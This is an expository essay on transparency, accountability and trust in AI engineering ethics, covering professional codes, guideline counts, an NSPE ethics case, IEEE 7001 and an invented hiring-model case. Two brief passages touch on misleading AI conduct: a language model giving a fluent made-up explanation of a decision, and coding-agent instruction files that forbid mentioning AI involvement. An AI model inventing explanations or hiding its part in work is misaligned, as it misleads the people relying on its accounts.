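# Transparency, Accountability and Trust in the Engineering Ethics of AI

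## Engineering ethics, deployed AI and the three terms

Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe to the public, their clients and employers, and their profession. It is also a body of written rules. American engineering societies began to adopt formal codes in the 1910s, after a series of bridge collapses, and the codes have since come to rank public safety first. Engineers who build artificial intelligence inherit these duties, at least formally. Codes, guidelines and laws written for AI also call for them to make systems transparent, ensure that someone is accountable for what the systems do, and earn the trust of the people who depend on them.

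### What engineers owe, and to whom

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), last revised in July 2019, shows both the ranking and its tensions. Engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", but they must also act as "faithful agents or trustees" of each employer or client. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate", but the code doesn't specify which authority that is. The code also states the duty of confidentiality twice. The first provision makes an exception for disclosures that the law or the code allows or requires, while the second, which covers an employer's technical processes, states no exception.

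An independent consultant can accept this more easily than an employee can. When a client insists on plans that break engineering standards, the code requires the engineer to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. A consultant who withdraws loses one job among several, but a salaried engineer may lose her only job, and she has to report the problem first to the people who can dismiss her.

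In 2020 the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) tried to ease such conflicts with a *Code of Ethics* that ranks engineers' duties to five groups. Society comes first, and protecting public health, safety and welfare outranks every other duty. The profession ranks above clients and employers, who rank above peers. But in explaining the new code, ASCE (2020) conceded that conflicts can still arise within a group, as when an employer and a client want different things.

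These duties bind licensed engineers most strongly, because a state board can enforce them. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) criticises exemptions in state law for leaving many practising engineers free of the legal and ethical requirements that bind their licensed colleagues. Direct counts of licences among AI builders are scarce, but indirect evidence suggests that few hold one. According to NCEES's *Squared* (2026), the yearly statistics of the council that sets American licensing exams, the United States had 537,991 resident engineering licensees in 2025. In the exam year 2024–25, 21 people sat the computer engineering exam for the first time, compared with 2,632 for electrical power. NCEES decided in 2018 to end a separate software engineering exam after April 2019, when it had drawn 81 candidates in five sittings.

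Most people who build AI almost certainly hold no engineering licence, so no board can revoke one. Computing has its own codes of ethics, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's, but *Responsible Engineering*, a textbook chapter from late 2023 on systems that use machine learning, finds few mechanisms for enforcing them. NSPE wants people who build or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to be held to the standards of licensure.

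### An invented case

Suppose a software firm sells employers a model that gives every job applicant a score from 0 to 100. The firm licensed a general language model from a larger company and trained it further on old CVs, each labelled with a recruiter's decision. A chain of hospitals buys the product and sets it to show its recruiters only applicants who score above 60. A nurse with fifteen years' experience and a two-year employment gap applies, scores 52, and receives a rejection the same night.

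A *deployed AI system* is an AI system in real use, together with the people and organisations that build, sell and run it. In this case, that includes the vendor, the company behind the language model, the hospital chain and its recruiters. The wide definition matters because the threshold of 60 contributed as much to the nurse's rejection as anything inside the model. The case also doesn't fit easily with NSPE's proposal on licensing, because losing a chance at a job is hard to call a matter of public safety, though the word "welfare" in the code might cover it.

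### Transparency

*Transparency* means making information about a system, its development or its use available to those who need it. A claim of transparency should therefore specify who learns what. The nurse needs to know about the model's use, namely that it scored her. The hospital chain needs to know about the model itself, namely how often it errs and whether it errs more often for women or for older applicants. An inspector would want to know about its development, starting with whose past decisions went into the training data. The vendor could publish a long technical description of the model without the nurse ever learning that it had scored her.

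*Explainability* is the part of transparency that concerns why a system gave a particular output. An explanation of the nurse's score of 52 might be that the gap in her employment lowered it by eleven points. *Traceability* means keeping records good enough to reconstruct what the system did and who decided what. In her case, the records would show which version of the model scored her CV, what the threshold was that night, and who had set it. A system can have one without the other. For example, the vendor might be able to explain its current model but have kept no copy of the one that scored the nurse in March.

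An individual engineer has limited power to make a hiring model transparent, because the firm usually decides what to disclose. If she finds in testing that the model marks applicants down for career gaps, her duty of confidentiality bars her from giving the results to rejected applicants unless she can show that the public's welfare requires it.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

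Accountability has no settled meaning. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, mention a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The narrow definition most useful for engineering comes from Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines *accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

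If the vendor posts an essay about fairness on its website, it informs the public, but this isn't accountability because no particular forum can question the vendor. The hospital chain is a forum because it can demand answers from the vendor and cancel the contract. The nurse can write to the hospitals and ask what happened, but if they have no obligation to reply, they are not accountable to her, even if they choose to answer. A court or an equality regulator could make them answer.

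Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough to define accountability. Bovens also includes consequences, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. A consequence only has to be possible, and it can be informal, such as bad publicity. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish.

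*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality that people ascribe to an organisation. A vendor that calls itself "accountable" in its brochure is usually claiming the virtue, but the mechanism is what the nurse could use.

Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. Unlicensed AI builders mostly lack a professional forum, which is a body of peers with a disciplinary tribunal. Bovens also describes the problem of *many hands*, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, its head, any member it can reach, or each person in proportion to what that person did. Bovens thinks the proportionate approach is the most morally adequate. It also depends heavily on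 traceability, because somebody has to find out who did what.

*Responsibility* means having a duty, or deserving praise or blame for an outcome, whether or not anyone demands an account. An engineer at the vendor who skipped the test for career gaps to meet a deadline deserves some blame even if nobody asks her about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out four senses of the word that go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person can be responsible by having the duties of a role, causing something, being legally at fault for a harm, or being able to understand and control their conduct. The engineer has the role, while the recruiter who set the threshold caused the rejection more directly. The model also helped cause the rejection, but few people would say it has the capacity Hart had in mind.

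*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Software firms have been unusually good at avoiding it. *Responsible Engineering* describes how standard clauses in software licences have shielded companies and individual developers from claims over bugs and security holes. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the encyclopedia entry summarises, advises keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate. In the invented case, for example, the hospitals' insurer could pay the nurse a settlement on condition that she keeps quiet, which would meet the liability without anyone explaining what happened.

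### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform. *Trust* is reliance plus a further attitude that can be betrayed. For Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), that attitude is dependence on another's good will. The truster accepts that the other person could do harm and expects that they won't. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on him without trusting him. His habits were so regular that they used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. People often go on relying after trust has gone. Baier's example is a shopper who still has to buy food from the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves.

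Recruiters at the hospital chain rely on the score much as Kant's neighbours relied on him. If a fault gives every applicant a 50 for a morning, the recruiters have reason to be disappointed. If they learn that the vendor knew its model marked down applicants with career gaps, knew whom this hurt, and kept quiet to close the sale, they have grounds to feel betrayed by the vendor, not just disappointed. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could sensibly feel betrayed by the model itself.

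Baier drew her contrast a little less sharply than later writers did. She wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later reply, argues that most of the literature has ignored the milder possibility. That possibility seems worth keeping for engineering, where much of what goes wrong between firms, such as a promised correction that arrives six months late, lets people down without betraying them.

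Her appeal to good will has drawn more criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objections that people trust strangers without assuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adopts Katherine Hawley's alternative, which bases trust on commitment: a person who trusts a colleague to finish a job takes the colleague to be committed to finishing it, and relies on the colleague to keep that commitment. This account suits companies better, because the hospital chain has little idea whether the vendor wishes it well but knows what the vendor undertook to do.

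*Trustworthiness* consists of the qualities that justify trust or reliance, whether or not anyone trusts. It is a property of the trusted party, while trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, so either can exist without the other. Recruiters may trust a bad model or ignore a good one. Ideally, they would show *appropriate reliance*, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

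### What learned systems change

The model learned from past recruiters' decisions to take eleven points off for a career gap, though nobody at the vendor wrote that rule. *Responsible Engineering* warns that a screening tool trained on discriminatory hiring could learn to reject most female applicants in the same way. Learned components come without specifications, which complicates engineers' ordinary duty under NSPE's code to approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. Without a specification of what a correct score would be, it's hard to say what an engineer should check the model against.

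The supply chain increases the number of people involved in a system. Long before today's language models, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing pointed out that programmers who re-use code, or use a whole system in a new setting, may have little coordination with the people who first made it. It also noted that the person at fault for a harm, typically a designer, is often not the person whose action caused it, typically a user. The vendor's engineers cannot inspect the data used to train the language model they licensed, and the company that trained it may never have heard of the hospitals.

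Updates raise another problem. Licensed engineers work under a doctrine of *responsible charge*, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* describes an engineer actively engaged "from conception to completion". A bridge reaches completion, but the vendor retrains its model every quarter, and its supplier may replace the underlying language model in between. A test passed in January is therefore weak evidence about a score given in June. NSPE sensibly asks that upgrades to AI systems meet the same standard of care as the initial launch, though this is expensive.

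Finally, the vendor may add an *agent*, software that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It writes to applicants about gaps in their CVs, books interviews, and sends rejections overnight. Earlier writers on computing distinguished systems that recommend actions to a human user from systems that decide and act unattended, and they thought people were especially tempted to blame the computer in the second case. Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for an agent to take part in accountability relations itself, by giving accounts, demanding them from others, and working out in advance which records to keep. It is easier to imagine software giving explanations than to see what would count as a consequence for it, although Cranefield and Oren expect that a rational agent would work to avoid sanctions.

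### The assumed chain

A common assumption is that transparency makes accountability possible and accountability justifies trust, though it is seldom argued for at length. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the American standards institute that is now under revision, lists "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI. *Responsible Engineering* similarly holds that if users are to trust a system, they should know that a model is at work, have some insight into it, and be able to contest its decisions.

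Bovens only partly supports the step from transparency to accountability. He regards open information as a very important prerequisite, since a forum needs information to ask questions, but insists that it is not enough because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A notice telling the nurse that a model scored her CV would increase transparency without requiring anyone to answer to her.

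Cranefield and Oren cite research on public bodies and other organisations to link accountability to trust. In that research, the control that accountability brings improves performance, better performance raises trust, and giving an account also signals competence. As a drawback, they report that people who expect to answer for their decisions can become more cautious about change and pay more attention to extraneous factors. A deeper difficulty is that, past a certain point, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the hospital chain audits every score, it may have excellent grounds for relying on the vendor but little occasion to trust it. Definitions cannot settle whether disclosure in practice leads to questions that someone has to answer, or whether people then trust more, or more wisely, because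 these are matters of fact.

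## Why codes and guidelines put these three first

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments, universities and campaign groups, 129 of which date from 2017 to 2019. Researchers soon began to count the principles these documents had in common. Transparency comes first in the largest counts, and accountability is usually among the top five. Trust ranks much lower, even though the European Union's guidelines have "trustworthy" in their title.

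### How the counting works

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the first large counts. They gathered 84 documents up to April 2019, mainly by searching the web and following references between documents. One researcher attached a short label, called a code, to every relevant passage. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers grouped these into eleven principles.

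Suppose the vendor of the hiring software in the invented case posts a page promising to tell applicants when its model has scored them. A researcher coding the page might label that promise "disclosure". Jobin and colleagues filed disclosure under transparency, together with explainability, interpretability, communication and four other codes. The page would therefore count as one document in favour of transparency, the same as a forty-page treatment of the subject.

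They found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents (87%) using this method, and justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility, which included accountability and liability, appeared in 60 (71%), as did avoiding harm. Trust ranked eighth of the eleven principles, appearing in 28 documents (33%). No principle appeared in all 84.

Ienca and Vayena (2020) repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, using 116 documents and some help from software, which searched for the codes in six languages; a single match was enough. The ranking hardly changed, but this isn't much of an independent check, because they started partly from the earlier collection and used the same eleven groups.

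Corrêa and colleagues started from two public inventories and sorted what they found into 17 principles. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, instead chose a small set of major guidelines and left out company policies unless the press had made them well known. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, privacy and fairness ranked first in his results at 82% each, and accountability was slightly ahead of transparency.

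| Count | Documents | Transparency | Accountability or responsibility | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | 87% | 68% | 35% |
| Hagendorff, from the *State of AI Ethics Report* | 22 | 73% | 77% | no separate figure |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 82.5% | 67% | merged with reliability, safety and security (78%) |

The more recent *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counts mentions instead of documents, and only in the EU's ethics guidelines and its AI Act. Transparency leads there too, with 127 mentions to 112 for privacy and 98 for accountability, but a single long chapter on a topic could put it first in a count of mentions. The choice of documents matters just as much. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) draws on 13 documents from international bodies, eight of them from the EU, so any frequencies taken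 from them would mostly reflect the EU's preferences.

### What a high count means

How often a principle appears in a count depends on how broadly the coders defined it. Jobin and colleagues used eight codes for transparency but only one for trust, the word itself. They also put "remedy", "redress" and "challenge" under justice and fairness, though these belong at least as much under accountability on Bovens's definition, which includes consequences. A coder who followed Bovens might therefore have counted some additional documents under accountability, and might have excluded others that only urged people to act "with integrity", since people can do that without answering to a forum.

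Documents that count equally toward a principle's total can also demand different things. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents called for firms to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of the system's limitations, the uses of data or even the amount invested in AI. Few defined responsibility or accountability, and those that said who should answer for AI variously named developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". In a longer version of their study from 2024, Corrêa and colleagues contrast a framework that promises people a right to know and provides for audits with a guide that says people should be able to "look under the hood" but includes neither. They also found that a guide from the software company Sage placed some of the accountability on algorithms themselves.

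The samples lean heavily towards rich countries. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84 documents in the first count, and no African or South American country had one of its own. The 84 documents are also not all independent of each other, since they include three reports from the AI Now Institute and two editions of the same IEEE document. Above all, how often drafters mention a principle is poor evidence of how much weight they would give it. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should prevail when two conflict, which is when an engineer would most want to consult a guideline.

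Trust probably also scores low because drafters tend to treat it as the purpose of the other principles. Several of the guidelines in the first count call for AI to be transparent or understandable in order to build trust. According to one, AI needs trust to "fulfill its world changing potential". An engineer can write a log or an explanation, but trust is someone else's attitude, so it is awkward to put on a list of things to build. Trustworthiness fits better, though it is often used as a name for the whole list. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 conference papers, describes it as an approach that takes in reliability, fairness, explainability and accountability. The review also calls it "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it".

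A French research-ethics commission warned against too much trust in AI, and a few of the documents that Ienca and Vayena read argue that trust can exist only among peers and that nobody should extend it to AI. Jobin and colleagues take the worry seriously, because people who trust a system may scrutinise its makers less.

### The reasons drafters give

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, makes one of the more careful cases. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* sets four conditions for "informed trust". Its *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems* explains them with examples from the courts.

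The first is effectiveness, meaning evidence that the system is fit for its purpose. IEEE is concerned that the only people who test a system are often those who gain if it passes. For instance, defence lawyers who wanted to question the results of DNA-matching software have been unable to inspect it for flaws. The second is competence, meaning that makers must specify the skill a system requires and operators must have it. People judge their own skill badly. In a 2011 evaluation of searches through legal documents, one team thought it had found 81% of the relevant material when it had found 56%.

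Accountability, the third condition, requires "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made", because if a wrong risk score keeps someone in jail too long, nobody is held responsible. Transparency, the fourth, requires that the basis of a particular decision "always be discoverable", because judges, juries and defendants otherwise receive marketing claims or jargon instead of evidence.

IEEE's wording of the third condition is closer to explainability than to accountability in Bovens's sense, since a system can produce a rationale that nobody has a duty to defend. The evidence IEEE wants for this condition is closer to accountability, because it is a map of roles that would let an investigator trace each important decision to a responsible person. A court could use this traceability. Half of the conditions concern neither openness nor answerability. For example, a hiring model that kept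 perfect records but ranked nurses badly would fail on effectiveness. IEEE also accepts that openness has limits. If a tax office published the rules it uses to select returns for inspection, people would learn to evade them.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI based its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability covers open processes and explainable decisions, and the group's main argument for it is that people can't properly contest a decision without such information. The rejected nurse would have to learn that a model scored her, and that it took off eleven points for the gap in her employment, before she could dispute either. The group derived seven requirements from the four principles, including transparency and accountability, and counted auditing and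 redress as parts of accountability. It treated trust as the result of meeting the seven requirements rather than as one of them.

On both accounts, transparency is useful mainly for what it makes possible. Jobin and colleagues borrow a term from the philosophers Turilli and Floridi, who call transparency a "proethical" condition, one that enables or impairs other ethical practices. They suggest that this may partly explain transparency's lead. It is probably the simplest explanation, since drafters will want information whether they care about fairness or safety.

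### Less flattering explanations

Hagendorff offers a different explanation. Accountability, privacy, transparency and a few similar values are the "most easily operationalized mathematically", so they suit people who expect technical solutions to ethical problems. Corrêa and colleagues found that transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014 and did not take first place until 2018. They suggest that it may have risen because researchers already had solid techniques for interpreting models, and people are more comfortable worrying about a problem they have some idea how to solve than about one such as labour rights. Consistent with this, Ienca and Vayena found that companies tended to reduce transparency to technical methods for explaining a model's output, while data protection authorities stressed audits.

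*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and by far the largest count. It compared 40,079 instruction files that programmers wrote for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software, with Australia's eight official AI ethics principles. Two language models made the comparison, and people checked samples. Accountability appeared in 20.6% of the files, transparency in 16.0% and fairness in 5.6%. Trust was not counted because the Australian list doesn't include it.

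In these files the principles become narrow working rules. Accountability mostly means that the agent must get a person's approval before acting, for example before deleting something. Transparency means that it must summarise its changes and report what failed, although some files forbid mentioning that an AI took part. Fairness means translation and access for disabled users. Gao and colleagues closely read 93 fairness files and found none that dealt with discrimination or bias. The people the rules mention are mostly developers and maintainers, seldom the public. Gao and colleagues caution that many of the rules may simply be good software practice, and nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow them.

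This supports Hagendorff up to a point, because the parts of a principle that survive in these files are the ones a programmer can write as an instruction. But a rule that a person must approve a deletion is hardly mathematics, and the older counts don't fit his explanation well. Privacy has some of the best-developed mathematics in the field, including differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding measured noise to data. Yet only 56% of the documents in the first count mention privacy, while 71% mention responsibility, even though there is no formula for having to answer to someone. Hagendorff himself found that only one of his 22 guidelines included any notes on technical application, so if drafters chose these principles because engineers could implement them, they left nearly all of that work to others.

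In 2019, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a different criticism, that principles this abstract allow people to agree without settling anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the "principles problem" and notes that the documents never converged on how to put any principle into practice. The figures from Corrêa and colleagues support his criticism, since only 2% of their 200 documents offered practical tools and 98% were guidelines without legal force. Mittelstadt also compared AI development with medicine, where principles work better because doctors have a duty to their patients, share professional norms and answer to bodies that can discipline them.

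Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, gave the harshest explanation in 2019, when he complained that trustworthy AI was a marketing story invented by industry and that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. Others have suspected companies of publishing principles to avoid regulation. Ienca and Vayena think private self-regulation is especially open to this use because the firms have a conflict of interest.

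Metzinger's suspicion that industry set the agenda explains the prominence of transparency rather poorly. If it were right, one would expect industry's favourite principles to lead. But when Corrêa and colleagues broke their results down by issuer, governments cited transparency most, in 89.5% of their documents, while companies most often cited reliability (87.5%) and campaign groups fairness (88.2%). The suspicion explains the prominence of trust better, since Jobin and colleagues found companies especially keen to foster trust through education and awareness campaigns, which can raise trust in a system without improving it.

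Elizabeth Seger, whom Corrêa and colleagues cite, defends principles as a useful starting point for discussions of regulation and a way to bring a society's own culture into its rules. The sequence of events fits her view. According to the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, the number of AI bills passed into law rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The EU also passed a binding act after publishing its guidelines. But this doesn't show that the principles caused the laws, which might have come sooner without them.

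Ryan and Stahl (2021) answer the charge of vagueness more directly. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, they reviewed 91 guidelines and identified what each principle asks developers to do. Under transparency alone, the guidelines call for decisions that an outside auditor can reproduce, data that can be traced back to its collection, and notice to users that they are dealing with a machine. An engineer could act on any of these. However, Ryan and Stahl mostly cite a different document for each demand, so their list combines demands from many guidelines and is much longer than a list of what the guidelines agree on.

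### A code applied: NSPE case 24-2

Mittelstadt's contrast with medicine applies less well to licensed engineers, who have a code, state boards and a body of past cases. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (case 24-2), NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the code to an engineer who used AI.

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had to write a report for Client W on a newly recognised contaminant and prepare plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check A's drafts had just retired. A gave the client's information to an open-source AI program, which drafted the report. For the plans, A used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and to A. A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory look. A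 did not tell the client about either tool.

Client W found the report satisfactory but said it read as if two people had written it. The plans were worse because some dimensions were misaligned and they lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The Board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. A was competent in the subject and had verified the text. But A had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the Board considered equivalent to placing it in the public domain. A had also not documented the technical citations the report needed.

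For the plans, the Board saw nothing wrong with using an AI tool as such. A's violation was sealing the document without having maintained responsible charge. The Board compared the tool to an engineering intern. An engineer who hands a problem to an intern sets the constraints, challenges the proposed solution and accepts it only after understanding it, but A had skipped these steps. The Board also recalled an earlier case about a CD-ROM that was supposed to let any engineer design a highway by clicking on "Highways". In that case, it held that technology must never replace engineering judgment.

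NSPE's definition adds that reviewing drawings after somebody has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not responsible charge. A strict reader could object to the report on this ground too, since much of A's work on it was checking a draft the software had written. The Board accepted that careful checking and adjustment had kept the report under A's direction and control. It didn't explain how much involvement is enough before the draft exists, and engineers who use AI every day will need to know.

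The Board gave two views on disclosure. In its discussion, it reasoned that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the code's rule about giving credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, it found no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it. It still advised engineers to "consider" disclosure when AI plays a significant role, because it expected openness to prevent misunderstandings and strengthen trust. The Board therefore treated responsibility for the work as a firm duty, but telling the client about the AI only as good practice. This is a problem because Client W happened to be able to spot the errors. A client with less expertise would have had more need to know how A had produced the plans, and less chance of guessing.

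In its 2023 position statement on AI, NSPE wants builders of safety-critical systems held to the standards of licensure. It also treats transparency and accountability as parts of a trustworthy system and supports efforts to let users understand how AI reaches its decisions (NSPE, 2023). NSPE arguably expects more openness from the makers of an AI tool than the Board required of an engineer who used one.

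State boards can enforce their rules, and at least one has addressed AI directly. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, requires that licensees who use AI keep responsible charge over all the work, oversee every data input and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Licensees should not use AI for work in which they lack established competence. They must also keep records of inputs, methods, assessments of the tool and checks on its results, in a form that supports their claim to have been in responsible charge.

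The requirement for reproducible output is the strictest. Engineer A could presumably have drawn the groundwater plans by hand, given time, and a licensee who can do that is well placed to notice a missing safety feature. But the rule suits engineers who use AI much better than engineers who build it, because nobody can work out by hand what a large language model will produce. A strict reading would also rule out AI for any calculation too large to do another way, even where tests show that the AI does it well. The records are meant to satisfy the board, and the guidelines do not require engineers to tell the client about the AI.

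## What standards and laws require engineers to build and record

An engineer can't test a system against the word "transparent", so standards bodies have tried to turn principles like transparency into requirements that a system can pass or fail. Legislators, above all in the European Union, have made some of them into legal duties backed by fines. Much in both the standards and the laws depends on records made at the time.

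### Transparency graded by audience

IEEE 7001 is the most direct attempt to set a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, including robots and software such as chatbots and loan-recommendation systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. It defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient.

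The standard distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of 2021 would offer and the higher levels beyond common practice. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, keeps five levels for each audience, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The draft levels for robots, shortened here, show how the scales work.

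| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an established format, with high-level decisions added |
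| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Suppose the vendor of the hiring model supplies a written manual, and a recruiter who clicks on a score sees which parts of the CV raised or lowered it. The model then meets levels 1 and 3 for recruiters, who are its users. It misses level 2 because it has no interactive simulation, but the user levels are not cumulative, so it can still meet level 3. It misses level 4 because a recruiter can't ask what the nurse would have scored without her employment gap.

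Suppose the vendor logs every CV, the hospital's settings, the score, the time and the reasons for the score. Software has no physical surroundings to film, so the model meets level 1 for investigators only on a generous reading. The log clearly meets level 2, and the stored reasons seem to meet level 4. But the investigator levels are cumulative, and the vendor's own file format fails level 3, so the model stays at level 2. This seems harsh, since an investigator would learn more from the reasons than from a standard format. The vendor may also be unable to fix it, because in 2021 there was no established format for robots in general.

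The nurse fits neither column. She belongs to the general public, for whom level 1 requires a system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The scoring model never interacts with her, so the vendor could argue that this requirement doesn't apply.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead. They want the level reported for each audience, and an ethical risk assessment to guide the choice of levels. In one of their worked examples, the maker of a hospital cleaning robot stops at level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, the vendor of the hiring model would aim for level 4 because the model learns.

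In 2021, the "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today, a vendor can attach a language model that answers either question fluently, and an assessor who checks only that the function exists might approve a made-up explanation. The word "honest" in the definition should rule out such explanations. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence about its causes. The explanation of the nurse's score is testable because an engineer can fill the gap in a copy of her CV, run the model again, and see whether the score rises by eleven points.

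### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

IEEE 7001 leaves open how a firm should present most of this information, and AI researchers have developed several document formats for the purpose.

A *datasheet* records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, and took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet of operating characteristics. A datasheet for the hiring model's training data would disclose that the labels are past recruiters' decisions. It should also identify the employers and years the decisions came from, since data from a hiring freeze would train the model to reject unusually many applicants.

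A *model card* describes a trained model, ideally in a page or two. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their card covers the intended uses, the uses the developers advise against, the test data and the results. They asked for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, because an overall figure can hide poor results for some of them. The hiring model might agree with experienced recruiters on 90% of all applications but on only 70% of those from women over fifty.

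A *system card* covers the model and what surrounds it, such as filters, tools and safeguards. The leading AI developers use the name for long reports on tests they ran before a release, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The hiring product's threshold lies outside the model, so a system card is the natural place to document it. However, the vendor's customer, the hospital chain, sets the threshold, so the vendor would need information from the chain to complete the card.

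These formats are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and audits would have to check how fully firms complete them. In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) argue that much thinking about disclosure treats information as something that already exists and only needs releasing, and neglects whether the audience can interpret it. The formats share this weakness. Felzmann and colleagues also cite Maranke Wieringa's point that openness about how a system works doesn't explain why somebody thought it "good enough". For example, a model card might report the 70% figure without naming the person who saw it and approved the release anyway.

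### Reconstructing one rejection

Accountability requires records of particular events as well as descriptions of the system. Suppose the nurse complains in May about her rejection in March. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need roughly the following.

| Record | Entry in the nurse's case | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Training data version | The CVs and recruiters' decisions used for the January retraining | Vendor |
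| Language model version | The supplier's identifier and the date of its last change | Model supplier |
| Scoring model version | The January release, with its prompt and settings | Vendor |
| Input | Her CV as uploaded, and the text the software extracted from it | Vendor, hospital chain |
| Output | A score of 52, after a deduction of eleven points for the gap | Vendor |
| Threshold | 60, with the date and the name of whoever set it | Hospital chain |
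| Human action | None: no recruiter opened the application before the rejection went out | Hospital chain |
| Approvals | Who released the January version, who accepted it for use in the hospitals, and which test results each had seen | Vendor, hospital chain |

Together, the entries show that the rejection depended on two choices, the deduction and the threshold, each made by a different organisation. Without the deduction, the nurse would have scored 63 and a recruiter would have seen her application. A recruiter would also have seen it if the deduction had stayed but the threshold had been 50. An investigator with only the vendor's records, or only the hospital chain's, would probably blame the wrong organisation.

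The record needs two copies of the input, the original CV and the text extracted from it, because the software may have misread the CV. If it lost a column of dates during extraction, part of the two-year gap might not be real, and the fault would lie in a component that people don't usually think of as AI.

An investigator can learn what happened from a log but needs the model itself to test the explanation. The vendor would have to keep the January release with its prompt and settings, and the supplier would have to keep the underlying language model available. Language models can give slightly different outputs for the same input, so the investigator should repeat the test many times before concluding that the gap lowered the score by eleven points.

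Software can generate most of these entries automatically, but someone must agree to put their name to each approval. The approvals are the entries that matter most for the proportionate approach that Bovens favours.

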